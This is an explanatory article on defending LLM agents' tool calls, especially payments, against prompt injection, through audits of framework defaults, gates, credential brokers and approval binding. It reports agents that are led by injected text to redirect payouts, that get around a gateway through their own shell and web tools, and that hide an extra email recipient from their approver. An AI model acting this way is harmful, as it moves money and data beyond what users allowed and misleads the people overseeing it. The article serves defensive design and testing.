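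The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy's explanation was that the compiler had both its own authority and the customer's, and no way to keep them apart. An agent's software is in a similar position when it holds the firm's payment credential and takes the payee from a stranger's invoice. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a capability, a single object that both identifies the file and carries the permission to write to it. The accountant's token is a capability limited to one payment.

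### What the default code does

Mellafe Zuvic pinned an exact version of each library's public source code and read the path from the model's request to the running tool, to see whether any code on that path checks the argument values against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails.

| Library | How it runs a call | What it checks by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain, classic path | Finds the tool by name and runs it with the model's arguments | The tool exists and, in common cases, the arguments have the right form |
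| LangGraph | Does the same in a separate dispatch function | The same |
| LlamaIndex | Finds the tool by name and passes on the model's arguments | The tool exists |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Forwards the model's values to Stripe | The action is on a fixed list, and the API key permits that type of action |

LangChain also lets developers register callbacks, which are functions that it runs when an event such as a tool call occurs. A callback that returns "no" doesn't stop the tool from running.

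To show the effect, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a fixed call that redirects a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal dispatch code ran the call, which changed the payout account in a simulated merchant system. ScopeGate, a gate that Mellafe Zuvic built, blocked the same call, and the tool never ran. A second program reproduced the default behaviour in LlamaIndex. The finding about Stripe's toolkit comes from reading the code.

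The call was the same in both runs, so the gate must account for the different result. Mellafe Zuvic has published the code, so anyone can repeat the test. But because the call was fixed, the test doesn't measure how often a model would make such a request. Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion benchmark for that, in which injected text presents the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials and 15 flagship models in 18.9%. Individual models ranged from 0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to 100% (GPT-4o-mini). One person wrote all the attack texts, and the averages have no confidence intervals.

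Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached the same conclusion about LangGraph by another method. They ran version 1.2.10 with a scripted agent in place of the model, and calls outside the agent's task went through. They also inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and found no built-in authorisation in either. Both authors work for a company that sells an access-control product for agents, so they have an interest in the result, but readers can check the named versions themselves.

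### What the documentation promises

The frameworks' documentation is consistent with the audit. LangChain's *Security policy* tells developers to restrict permissions and to assume that a model may use its credentials in any way those permissions allow. Dantuluri and Sundi note that none of the frameworks they examined "claims to be an authorization system".

Developers can add checks themselves. LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes middleware, code that sits between the model's request and the tool and pauses a call until a person reviews it. The developer has to install it and list the tools it covers, and any unlisted tool runs without review. From version 1.3.3, the developer can also supply a function that examines the arguments and pauses only some calls, such as payments above $1,000.

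This function can let a rejected call run. LangChain warns that the function runs again when the agent resumes, and if it no longer requires a pause, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. Suppose a firm's rule pauses payments once the day's total passes $1,000. If a payment is paused before midnight and the accountant rejects it just after, when the total has reset to zero, the payment goes through. A fail-closed design would keep the first result or refuse the call when the two results differ.

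Version 1.4.6 added a mode that reviews each call separately, and LangChain plans to make it the middleware's default in the next major release. Developers will still have to install the middleware. The new mode can also make the same payment twice. If a program submits several decisions together and one is invalid, the tools for the others may run while their requests still appear to be waiting. Answering those requests again runs the tools a second time. A redemption record at the executor would catch the repeat.

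In LlamaIndex, whoever writes the tool is responsible for adding the check. LlamaIndex's *Human in the loop* shows a tool that signals that it needs input and waits for a person's reply. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* gives an example of a hook, added through another company's agent framework, that pauses a refund for approval.

The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote server for agents, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, refunds and several kinds of money transfer can require human confirmation when an agent acts with a user's credentials. The user reviews the request on Stripe's website, and Stripe then gives the agent an approval token for a second attempt. The requirement depends on the action, so the same general tool for writing data needs confirmation to create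 a refund but not to create a customer record. Stripe doesn't say there whether the token works only once or is tied to the refund's amount.

None of the three projects appears to have replied publicly to the audit or since made per-call authorisation a default in its library. LangChain's position is fairly clear from the rules of the programme it launched on 30 July 2026 for reporting security faults in its open-source code. Under them, LangChain doesn't count prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it exploits a fault in the framework's code, and it considers it expected behaviour when the framework runs developers' code as designed. LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from February, already excluded most gaps in best practice without demonstrated impact.

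There is a good argument for that position, since LangChain's maintainers can't know which suppliers a firm pays and so can't write its policy. They could, however, make the framework refuse to run a tool with side effects until the developer has supplied a policy or explicitly declined to. That would follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, but it would mean extra work for everyone who builds a harmless prototype. Mellafe Zuvic describes the findings as candidates for hardening, and doesn't claim that the libraries contain vulnerabilities either.

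### ScopeGate's five stages

ScopeGate receives a proposed call and either allows or denies it, without consulting a language model. It has five stages:

1. **Scope.** The operator's policy must list the tool. ScopeGate refuses a misspelt name or a tool that nobody has listed.
2. **Authorisation.** Each restricted argument must have a value on the operator's list. In the payout test, the list held only the merchant's own account, so the call failed here.
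3. **Money ceiling.** The amount of a payment or refund must be a finite number between zero and the limit for that tool.
4. **Idempotency.** If the policy requires an idempotency key, trusted software outside the model must have supplied one.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows a call only if it has passed every earlier stage, and it treats an error in its own code as a refusal.

An earlier version of the money check refused an amount if it was greater than the ceiling. It let through NaN ("not a number"), a special value for undefined results, because testing whether NaN is greater than any number returns "false". The repaired check requires the amount to be finite and within the range, so it refuses NaN.

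The operator must write the lists and limits without using anything the model has produced. Otherwise an injected instruction could change both the payee and the list meant to catch the change. A firm could easily get this wrong by filling its list from the recipients saved in its Stripe account. Stripe marks sending money as needing confirmation, but it doesn't mark setting up a recipient that way, so the agent might be able to add an account to the list itself.

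ScopeGate's published algorithm is also less specific than the accountant's token. It checks each argument separately, so an agent could pay one listed supplier the money owed to another. If the operator has set no list for an argument, any value is allowed. The ceiling applies to single calls, so with a limit of $500, ten refunds of $500 all pass. The idempotency stage requires a key but keeps no record of used ones, so the receiving service has to recognise repeats. The operator's policy defines what the firm permits in general, but the firm still needs a token or a stored approval to establish that somebody agreed to make this payment once.

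### How much the zeros exclude

Mellafe Zuvic reports three tests of ScopeGate. In the first, it allowed none of 48 prepared attacks, which included altered spellings, invisible characters, wrong data types, unusual amounts and missing keys. In the second, a language model, GLM-5.2, had 40 attempts to get a forbidden call past the gate and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls the model produced. The other 11 attempts were 9 malformed outputs and 2 harmless calls. In the third, ScopeGate refused none of 10 legitimate calls.

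A small sample can show zero failures even when the true failure rate is well above zero. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. When p is small, this limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Test | Result | Limit by the rule of three | Exact limit |
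|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared attacks allowed | 0 of 48 | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| Unauthorised calls allowed in the adaptive run | 0 of 29 | 10.3% | 9.8% |
| Legitimate calls refused | 0 of 10 | 30% | 25.9% |

The last limit is too high to be very useful. A firm that makes 1,000 legitimate payments a month could have over 250 of them refused, and the test would still have had about a 5% chance of finding nothing wrong. Mellafe Zuvic would need about 300 trials without a failure to bring any of these limits down to 1%.

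For the two attack tests, even these limits are optimistic. The calculation assumes independent trials drawn from the attacks the gate will face in use. Mellafe Zuvic chose the 48 prepared attacks, and the result of zero came after the gate's developer had repaired the NaN fault they exposed. In the adaptive run, each attempt drew on earlier refusals, so the 29 calls weren't independent. A real attacker could also make far more than 40 attempts. Mellafe Zuvic says the zeros hold only for these attacks and this number of attempts.

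### Calls that never reach the gate

All 48 prepared attacks went to ScopeGate for a decision. The audit counts a "bypass" only when the gate wrongly allows a forbidden call. Its count of zero bypasses therefore doesn't measure whether a call could reach the tool without going through the gate. The payout test shows that this can happen, because LangChain's ordinary dispatch code ran the call when nothing sent it through ScopeGate.

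Mellafe Zuvic describes three places for the gate: inside the application, in a separate program on the same machine, or in a central gateway. The evaluation used the first. He claims the same protection in all three, provided that every call with side effects passes through the gate. The developer has to ensure this, and the audited code shows how easily it can fail. LangChain's classic path and LangGraph use different dispatch functions, so a check added only to LangGraph doesn't cover an older agent that still uses the classic path.

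Moving the check into the payment function would cover both paths, because each ends by calling that function. It wouldn't cover other tools that can make payments. If the agent can also run shell commands or send arbitrary web requests, and the payment key is on the same machine, it can contact the bank without calling the payment function.

A check on the receiving side, such as Stripe's confirmation page, doesn't depend on how the developer arranges the agent's code. But Stripe describes the confirmation for agents that connect through its MCP server with a user's credentials, so it may not apply to a script that calls Stripe's ordinary interface with its own key. To prevent an agent from bypassing the check this way, the firm has to keep the key away from the agent and block its direct network access to the payment service.

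## Closing the direct route to a tool: gateways and credential brokers

The bank's interface accepts the firm's API key without a token, so a better token can't close the direct route to the bank. The firm therefore has to decide where the checks run, who holds the API key and which machines can reach the bank.

*Continuity* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) proves a general version of this point. It groups calls by effect, so an email, a web request and a shell command belong together if each can send the same file to an outsider. If an attacker can reach any path that produces a protected effect without passing the final checkpoint, the guarantee fails for that whole group, however well the other paths are guarded. The proof takes one step, in which the attacker uses the unguarded path.

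Zheng and Yang's program, also called Continuity, follows an action from the user's original permission to its effect. Each component signs a record of what it received and passed on, and a final checkpoint accepts a single-use permit for the exact action. They tested 32 kinds of fault in each of four settings, such as payments and email, with 20 variations of each fault per setting, for a total of 2,560 attacks. The complete program blocked all of them and finished all 700 harmless tasks.

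As a negative control, Zheng and Yang stopped requiring every path to pass through the checkpoint. An alternative route then produced the effect at once, although every signature and permit check on the normal route still worked. Across the suite, this change let harmful effects through in 24 of the 128 classes. The alternative route itself accounts for only four of these, since it is one kind of fault in four settings. The other 20 match the number of classes that reopened when they separately switched off the checkpoint's tests for replay, caller, exact action and revocation. A route around the checkpoint probably skips all of these tests.

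A generator produced the attacks, no language model was involved, and the effects existed only in memory. The numbers show how the program's parts depend on each other, but they don't measure how often attackers find an unguarded route.

### Three mitigations in aiAuthZ

*aiAuthZ*, by Sai Varun Kodathala, describes a gateway that runs on a different machine from the agent. Users sign each message they send to the agent, and every tool call must cite the latest message that the gateway has verified. The gateway then checks the call against that user's role and a policy that the agent can't read or change. One message can support several calls for a limited time, so it works more like a short session than the accountant's single-use token, but neither stops a call that bypasses the gateway.

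Kodathala saw this happen in tests with two agent runtimes that had their own shell, file and web tools. When those tools stayed enabled beside the gateway, the model used them for the sensitive action and never called the gateway. The gateway's default mode makes this easier because it only returns a verdict and leaves the agent's runtime to run the tool, which the runtime can do without requesting a verdict. In an optional mode, the gateway itself forwards approved calls to the service.

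Kodathala ranks three mitigations from weakest to strongest. The weakest is a conformance checker, a command-line program that reads the configuration files of common agent runtimes. It reports a failure if a configuration includes both the gateway and built-in tools that do the same work. In a test, it passed a locked-down configuration and failed one that left the built-in tools on. Kodathala recommends running it with the automatic tests on each change, not just at installation. But the checker can only report a problem, and it can't find a route that doesn't appear in those files, such as a script with its own copy of the bank's key.

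A stronger measure is to restrict the network. The agent runs on an internal network whose only exit leads to the gateway, and it can't access the host machine's files. A built-in web tool may still run, but its request can't reach the bank. This restriction blocks even routes that nobody thought to list, as long as they start on the agent's machine. It doesn't cover another computer that holds the key, or a payment service on the same internal network. If the agent uses a hosted model, it must exchange text with the model's provider, so the firm has to allow that traffic and limit where it can go.

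The strongest mitigation is a credential broker, where the gateway keeps the secrets and the agent writes a named placeholder where the bank's key would go. Once the gateway has approved a call, it replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the call. The agent's machine then holds no long-lived credentials, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has no key to send to the bank. This works only for services that require a credential. An internal database that accepts calls from any machine on its network would still accept a direct call.

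An attacker who controls the agent can also send requests through the broker. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for healthcare, puts a small proxy beside each agent to hold the agent's keys. A compromised agent can reach the proxy but not the keys, and the proxy limits the destination, size and frequency of requests. Those limits don't check who gets paid, so the broker still needs a token or a policy for the action itself. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a similar gap in a commercial vault, which its developers tested in their own account. The agent completed authenticated calls without holding a reusable credential, but action authorisation and human approval were still unfinished.

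Kodathala's main experiment tested the gateway's policy, not the three mitigations. It used 15 models and eight attack scenarios, although one model completed only four. In 44 of the 116 combinations, the model attempted a dangerous call, and the policy refused every attempt. Kodathala acknowledges that a rule against using a tool will naturally refuse calls to it. In a live test, the gateway also blocked all four dangerous calls a model sent it. The paper reports no attempt to escape the restricted network or to reach a service without the broker, so the case for the two stronger mitigations rests on their design.

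### The Sovereign Execution Broker

The broker in *aiAuthZ* stores keys that may remain valid for months. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe one that obtains a temporary credential for each approved action. It controls changes to cloud systems, such as opening a port in a firewall. A separate admission service approves the change and signs a certificate, which does the job of the accountant's token. The broker then works in this order:

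1. It checks the certificate's signature, validity period, policy version and revocation status, and compares the request with the approved change. It also checks whether the target has changed since the approval, and refuses if it can't enforce every limit in the certificate.
2. It adds the certificate's identifier and nonce to a database that rejects duplicates.
3. It asks the cloud provider for a temporary credential limited to the approved action and target.
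4. It makes the change and signs a record of the result.

The agent has no standing credential that can change anything. The cloud platform also accepts changes only from the broker and the temporary identities the broker creates. If the firm misses a credential when removing the agent's access, the platform still blocks any change attempted with it. The accountant's firm could copy this arrangement only if its bank let it restrict payments to a single identity.

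Temporary credentials last 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, and 900 seconds on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the shortest period AWS allows. A thief can reuse a stolen credential during that time, because the nonce only stops the broker from obtaining a second credential for the same certificate. In the firewall example, AWS may be able to limit the credential to one firewall but not to one port. The broker's proxy checks the port, so the firm also has to make AWS reject calls that don't come through that proxy.

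To allow revocation, each certificate contains the value of a central counter at the time of approval. Advancing the counter revokes every earlier certificate. The broker fetches the counter every five seconds and trusts its copy for no longer than that, so it can still accept a revoked certificate for a few seconds. In He and Yu's tests, it took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 at most, before the broker refused all revoked certificates. If the broker can't reach the revocation service, it refuses every request once its copy expires.

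They also ran 1,000 cases of each of nine faults, including missing certificates, replays and an unreachable revocation service. The broker refused every request, although when the revocation service was unreachable it did so once its copy of the counter had expired. In 50 simulated crashes, it never made a change twice, because it gave the platform an idempotency key. If a platform neither supports such keys nor lets the broker look up the result, the broker treats the certificate as used, and the agent needs a new approval. None of the nine faults was a direct call to the cloud platform, and the security proof assumes that the platform rejects such calls.

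### Controlling effects and controlling data

Even if an executor blocks an agent's payment, an agent that has already read the bank password could pass it to another program, which could then access the bank directly. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) therefore uses two separate controls. Only an executor outside the agent's runtime can cause external effects, and it first checks that the policy approved the exact request. A gateway stores sensitive data and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. The agent can use the reference to ask for an invoice to be sent to a manager, but only the executor can replace the reference with the invoice itself.

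To separate the effects of the two controls, Ma and Schmid switched each one off and counted leaks in 24 attacks per configuration:

| Executor check | References in place of data | Leaks in messages between agents | Leaks in shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0 | 0 |
| Off | On | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 5 | 2 |
| Off | Off | 6 | 1 |

The references prevented the leaks, and the executor check made almost no difference to the number of leaks. The samples are small, however. If the references had no effect, a difference as large as 0 against 5 would still occur about one time in 20, by an exact test. The differences in shared memory could easily be due to chance.

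A larger comparison in *SecureClaw* supports the same conclusion. Fatmi's Faramesh, which controls effects but not data, stopped all 2,000 attacks in a benchmark of harmful actions. In a benchmark of leaks, Faramesh let data escape through messages between agents in 92.7% of 496 attacks, the same rate as with no defence. With SecureClaw, the rate was 0.2%.

A payment test showed that references don't prevent unauthorised effects. With the executor check on, SecureClaw allowed a legitimate payment and refused four others, which had a changed amount, a changed payee, a forged approval or a reused approval. With the check off, all four went through. In a larger suite, the executor refused all 25 attacks, including a request with no approval, and accepted four legitimate requests. Ma and Schmid call this a bypass suite, but none of its requests went around the executor, just as no call in ScopeGate's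 tests went around the gate. They warn that their guarantees lapse if the executor doesn't control every interface that can cause an external action, and advise operators to keep an inventory of these interfaces.

The summaries can still reveal secrets. Ma and Schmid compared 12 pairs of texts that differed within their first 512 characters, and the summary revealed the difference every time. A password near the top of an email could therefore reach the agent.

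### Auditing the routes

These experiments can't tell a firm which unguarded routes it has. The designs suggest an audit in five steps:

1. **List every interface that can cause the effect.** The auditor should start from the effect, such as money leaving the account, and not from the list of registered tools. Zheng and Yang name direct calls through software libraries, browser automation, shell commands, remote agents and recovery procedures. Scheduled jobs and emergency access belong on the list too.

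2. **Find who holds credentials for each interface.** The audit in *Caging the Agents* found keys in shell settings, in configuration files that any user could read, and in agents' working folders. The bank's own list of active keys may include some that a search of the firm's machines missed. When the firm moves a key into a broker, it should also have the bank replace the key, because old copies would otherwise still work.

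3. **Make the executor itself verify the token.** A gateway's verdict has no force if the executor also accepts calls without one. The executor must also compare the call with what the approver saw. Zheng and Yang tested a policy check at the gateway combined with a permit for the final action, and 65.6% of attacks still succeeded. One weakness was that a component between the two could change the action before it received its permit.

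4. **Authenticate the router to the executor.** The executor should accept connections only from the component that is supposed to present tokens. With mutual TLS, both sides of a connection prove their identity with certificates before they exchange any requests. *Agyn* (2026), a platform for running agents, gives each agent its own certificate and limits which services it can contact. Dantuluri and Sundi tie each token to the identity of one program, so a stolen copy is useless to another. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping agents' keys in hardware in place of secrets that somebody could copy. An authenticated connection doesn't replace the token, because a faulty router can send an unapproved call over it, as OpenClaw's gateway did.

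5. **Test that a call without a token fails.** The tester should try every route on the list from the agent's own machine, with every credential available there, against a test account. The account's records are better evidence than an error message, since a call can take effect and still return an error. The same call with a valid token should succeed. If it fails too, the service may simply be down. The tester should repeat the exercise after each change to the system, and also while the redemption record or the revocation service is unreachable.

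The last step covers only the routes that the auditor found in the first step. The network restriction in *aiAuthZ* is useful because it can block a route that the auditor missed.

### Delay, outages and a valuable target

Every check adds some delay, but the four papers measure different amounts of work:

| System | Added time | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | 0.006 to 0.030 ms | A decision on the gateway's own machine |
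| Continuity | 7.17 ms (median) | Signing and checking the chain, the permit and a simulated effect |
| SecureClaw | 15.4 ms (average) | A policy check on one machine |
| SecureClaw with two policy servers | 148.6 ms (average) | The same, with both servers on one machine |
| Sovereign Execution Broker, Kubernetes | 28.2 ms (median) | Database writes, a check of the target's state and a temporary credential |
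| Sovereign Execution Broker, AWS | 136.9 ms (median) | The same |

The figure for *aiAuthZ* is too low to represent a complete deployment. Kodathala writes that it includes two encrypted database writes, but the broker in *Names Are Not Objects* took several milliseconds per request, mostly waiting for its disk. The *aiAuthZ* figure probably excludes that wait, and it doesn't include the network trip to the gateway.

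He and Yu used live cloud services, so their figures are more realistic, but their conclusion gives a different total for AWS, 195 ms. The paper also gives two figures for obtaining an AWS credential, 46.7 and 105.2 ms. The difference between these figures explains the difference between the totals, so one set may be left over from an earlier measurement. Even 195 ms hardly matters for a payment or a firewall change, but it would for a system that makes thousands of changes a second. AWS also began to reject requests for temporary credentials once the broker exceeded about 240 a second.

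Strict checks also block some legitimate work. In a banking test of *aiAuthZ*, the list of known payees blocked one genuine payment to a new payee, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. If that payment accounts for the whole drop, the test had only about five harmless tasks. With *SecureClaw*, the share fell from 70.1% to 60.8% across 97 tasks.

A broker is also a single point of failure, since an outage stops every agent from making any change. He and Yu ran three copies of their broker, which all need the same record of used nonces. They also provide an emergency route for human operators, with its own credentials, approval rules and log. Because this route deliberately bypasses the normal checks, the audit should cover it, and no agent should be able to reach its credentials. If a firm has no emergency route, somebody may copy the bank's key to a laptop during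 an outage, which is a worse way around the checks.

The broker may also become the most valuable target on the network. Kodathala states that an intruder with full control of the gateway's machine defeats the design. How much this adds to the risk depends on where the keys were before. If five machines each have a copy of the bank's key, moving it to a broker leaves one place to attack instead of five, and an intruder gains no more than before. If the firm puts the keys for twenty services in one broker, a single break-in exposes them all.

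*Agyn* divides this risk by giving each secret only to the container that needs it. A container is an isolated environment for one program. The secret usually goes to the container for a tool's server, and never to the agent's. An intruder who breaks into one tool's container doesn't get the other tools' secrets, but the firm has more containers to maintain.

Temporary credentials reduce the damage if one leaks into a log. They help much less if an intruder controls the broker, because the broker can keep requesting new ones. A daily payment limit set at the bank would still apply, as long as the broker's credential can't change it.

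## Valid tokens for the wrong action: approvals and signed payments

Once the firm has closed the side routes, every payment reaches the bank through the executor with a genuine, unused token. The payment may still differ from the one the accountant approved. Somebody may have changed the call after she approved it, or her screen may have shown it incorrectly. A call can also do more than its fields show, even if nobody has changed it.

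### What the argument digest has to cover

The argument digest protects against changes to the call. When the executor receives a call q, it continues only if

H(C(q)) = h

where C(q) is the canonical form of the call, H is the hash function and h is the digest in the token.

The comparison protects only what goes into C(q). If the digest covers the payee and the number 500 but not the currency, an approval for 500 dollars also matches a payment of 500 pounds. If the call names "supplier 17" and the payment service looks up the bank details later, the digest stays the same when somebody changes those details. The issuer should fill in defaults and look up references before it hashes the call, so that the accountant approves an account number.

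*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives each tool a fixed list of typed arguments. The gateway refuses any argument not on the list and allows at most one amount and one currency per call, so there is no doubt which figure the accountant approved. The paper compares this with dynamic linking, a European rule from 2018 for remote payments. Under this rule, the payer must see the amount and the payee, the code they enter must be tied to both, and changing either invalidates the code. An agent's call may have many more arguments than a card payment, and the digest has to cover them all.

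### Running the stored call

With a digest, the executor still runs the copy of the call that the agent sends. Its safety depends on comparing that copy correctly and then running exactly what it compared. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up) that follows a stronger rule:

1. The agent proposes the payment. The gateway stores the call in canonical form with its digest, and gives the agent only an identifier.
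2. The accountant's phone shows a card that the gateway has built from the stored call. If she approves, the phone signs a value that depends on the digest.
3. The agent returns with the identifier. In one indivisible step the gateway marks the approval as used, and it then runs the stored call.

If the agent resends the arguments and they differ from the stored ones, ASU's gateway refuses the request, whereas OpenClaw's repaired gateway ignores most such changes and runs its stored plan. A fault in ASU's comparison does less harm than a fault in an ordinary digest check, because ASU's gateway never runs the resent arguments.

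The phone signs with a passkey, a private key that stays on the device. The value it signs is

c = H(JCS({label, h, id, n, g}))

where JCS is the canonical form from RFC 8785, h is the call's digest, id identifies the approval and n is a nonce. If the accountant also allows similar payments in future, g is the digest of that permission. Because each value has its own named field, two different sets of values can't produce the same bytes, as they might if the software simply joined them end to end.

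The gateway needs the bank credential to run the stored call itself. For tools that run elsewhere, ASU can issue a short-lived token containing the digest. The receiving service has to check the call against the digest and make sure the token is used only once.

Many agent frameworks don't yet tie an approval to the specific call that was approved. Kodathala and colleagues tested eight approval mechanisms. Three kept the approved call fixed. One resisted changes made through its normal interface but not changes to its stored session. In the other four, the call could change between approval and execution. LangGraph, for example, runs whatever arguments are in the saved state when the agent resumes. These results describe the frameworks' defaults, and developers can add a check that the call about to run matches the approved one.

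In scripted trials, a session-wide approval let through every attempt to change the arguments, reuse the approval, extend it to another recipient or redirect a file link, while ASU stopped them all. This result follows almost directly from ASU's design, as the paper acknowledges, so it mainly confirms that the program works as intended.

A stored call can also become outdated. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a firm that approves an invoice payment and then blocks the supplier. The call is unchanged, but the approval no longer applies because the system ties it to the state of the firm's records. *PACE* uses version numbers for the same purpose.

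### What the approver sees

Storing the call doesn't prevent a wrong payment if the accountant approved it based on a misleading description. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent adds a hidden copy to another address and doesn't mention the copy in its description. The gateway's approval card still lists both recipients in its title, because the gateway takes them from the call rather than from the agent's description.

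The card also puts each value in quotation marks with its type, makes invisible characters visible and keeps the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted. A display can mislead even when the signature covers the right field. For example, the sample payment card for Google's AP2 shows a name the merchant chooses, but the mandate binds the merchant's identifier, so two merchants can look the same to the buyer.

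Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect of the display by replaying 609 attacks from AgentDojo in which the agent misrepresented its request. Two programs stood in for the human approver. One compared the display with the user's task, and the other treated the agent's text as true whenever it appeared.

| What the approver saw | Attacks that succeeded, comparing approver | Attacks that succeeded, trusting approver |
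|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 54% | 54% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |
| Full card with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| Full card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

The comparing approver checked the whole card against the correct one, which is more than most people would do. The trusting approver ignored the card whenever the agent had provided anything to read. A real accountant would probably behave somewhere between the two, but the study had no human participants, so it doesn't show where. Leaving the agent's explanation off the card seems sensible, since it does the comparing approver no harm and protects the trusting one.

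Some agents now send approval requests to a language model. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. The models refused 30% of the attacks when given the agent's description and 98% when given the gateway's card. They refused none of the harmless requests when given the description, but 16% when given the card. Most of those refusals occurred because the test materials had placeholder text where a real message would be. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

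A clear approval card doesn't prevent fatigue. When the agent sent one request after another, a simulated approver who sometimes missed details let an attack through in 45% to 60% of trials, even with limits on the number of requests. The miss rates were assumed, so the results show that the problem remains but not how common it would be.

The accountant also has to trust the page that displays the card. A passkey signs the value it receives without showing the user what that value means, so a dishonest page could display one payment and have the phone sign another. Kodathala and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that a call runs only if the user approved it. The proof assumes that the page is honest, that only the user can register the first passkey, and that the user decides based on the card, not the agent's explanation. When they removed any one of these assumptions, the proof software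 found an attack.

### Checking again at the moment of dispatch

An agent that works through a web browser often has no complete call to store, because the web page builds the request and can change it after the user approves. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the request again as it leaves the browser.

Before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form itself. The browser shows these details in its own interface, which the page can't alter. If the user approves, the software records the recipient and amount and compares them with the outgoing request. It ignores differences in spacing and capitalisation, but if the recipient or amount has changed, it blocks the request and shows the approval prompt again.

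In tests with five language models, attacks succeeded in 78% of trials without confirmation and in 72% with an ordinary confirmation that repeated the page's button label. None succeeded with the card. Agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card, compared with 80% without any confirmation. In one scenario, the page replaced the payee between approval and submission, and only the comparison at dispatch stopped the payment.

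A program again played the user and refused every action that the card marked as high risk. The zero result shows that the card contained the information needed to refuse these attacks, but a hurried person might ignore the warning. Irshad and colleagues leave a systematic test of changing pages to future work.

The results also include only 248 of the 576 trials expected from the two main models, based on 24 scenarios, four arrangements and three repetitions for each model. Irshad and colleagues excluded trials in which the agent did nothing or reached no clear outcome, which may make the completion rates look better than they were.

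*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes IntentFlow, a program that also checks a call just before it runs. IntentFlow first compares the call with the user's request. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a summary to their manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A check on where the address came from accepts it, because the directory is a trusted source. IntentFlow refuses the call because the user asked for the summary to go to their manager.

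After allowing a call, IntentFlow hashes the tool's name and arguments. It recomputes the hash immediately before running the tool and refuses the call if the two differ. This stops a call that was changed after it was allowed, but if IntentFlow allowed the wrong recipient in the first place, the hashes will still match.

A check on sources alone let through 50.5% of 200 synthetic attacks, and IntentFlow let through 12.0%. In a separate test with 50 wrong values from trusted sources, the source check allowed all 50 and IntentFlow allowed none. Ameur and colleagues didn't test the recomputed hash separately, so we can't tell from these results how much it contributes.

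The 24 attacks that still succeeded all changed text that the agent had to write itself, such as an email's subject or a file's contents. The digest will match even if a harmful message goes to the correct recipient.

The main tests also gave IntentFlow a correct list of what the user had authorised. In practice, the software has to work this out from the request. When it refused every unclear case, only 14 of 30 legitimate requests to data services ran. When it could ask a simulated user who always answered correctly, 28 ran.

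### Signed payments that allow more than they show

In all these designs, the approved call describes the action that the tool will run. A signed payment can instead give somebody else the power to act later. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in cryptocurrency wallets, which hold the keys that sign payments. The buyer approves a payee, an asset, a maximum amount and a period. The wallet then signs an object whose effect depends on a contract, a program on the blockchain.

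Suppose the accountant approves paying a supplier $500 by Friday, and the wallet signs an object that names the supplier, $500 and Friday. The object may be a permission to spend the firm's money, not a payment to the supplier, in which case whoever controls the supplier's key can choose where the $500 goes. Friday may be the deadline for registering the permission, with no limit on when it can be used. Every field matches the approval, but a thief who steals the supplier's key next month could send the money to a stranger. You et al. suggest an honest description of a similar permission worth 25 USDC: "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever".

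They define safety by everything the object makes possible. Let M be the buyer's mandate and σ the signed object. Auth(σ) is the set of all sequences of transfers that somebody holding σ could cause, and ⟦M⟧ is the set of sequences that the mandate allows. The object respects the mandate if

Auth(σ) ⊆ ⟦M⟧

A sequence belongs to ⟦M⟧ if every transfer uses the approved asset and network, goes to an approved payee and takes place within the approved period, and the total stays within the maximum. The definition takes into account that a dishonest agent or merchant may use the object at any time and try to reuse it.

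To test existing checks, You and colleagues generated 2,130 signed objects and ran 62,979 short programs against a local copy of the contracts. For 1,680 objects, at least one program made a transfer that the mandate forbade. The signatures were valid, so the researchers counted how many of these objects each check would accept:

| Check | Unauthorised objects accepted, out of 1,680 |
|---|---|
| Simulate the intended payment | 840 |
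| Match payee, amount, asset and network | 570 |
| Match those fields and check the expiry | 295 |
| Match the fields, check the expiry and require permitted addresses | 265 |
| Closure, the researchers' own checker | 0 |

Simulation misses many cases because it runs only the intended payment. The wallet moves no money when it signs a permission to spend, so the simulation looks harmless.

The 295 objects that passed the field and expiry checks had different faults. In 90 of them, the payment became valid before the approved period began, which a start-date check would catch. Another 30 were pairs of authorisations for the same purchase. Each was within the maximum, but together they paid twice, much like the second token that CapLease prevents. A further 55 were just outside a limit, and 30 relied on a contract that didn't enforce the payee named in the object.

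The remaining 90 let the named payee send the money elsewhere, use it after the approved period, or both. No field values can make these objects safe under the strict definition, so the wallet has to refuse that type. You et al. prove that, for the 13 types they studied, an object that can move money respects a mandate only if it fixes who gets paid, caps the total and limits when the money can move. These limits have to come from the signed fields or the contract's code. For an ordinary transfer, the proof also assumes that the network carries it out immediately.

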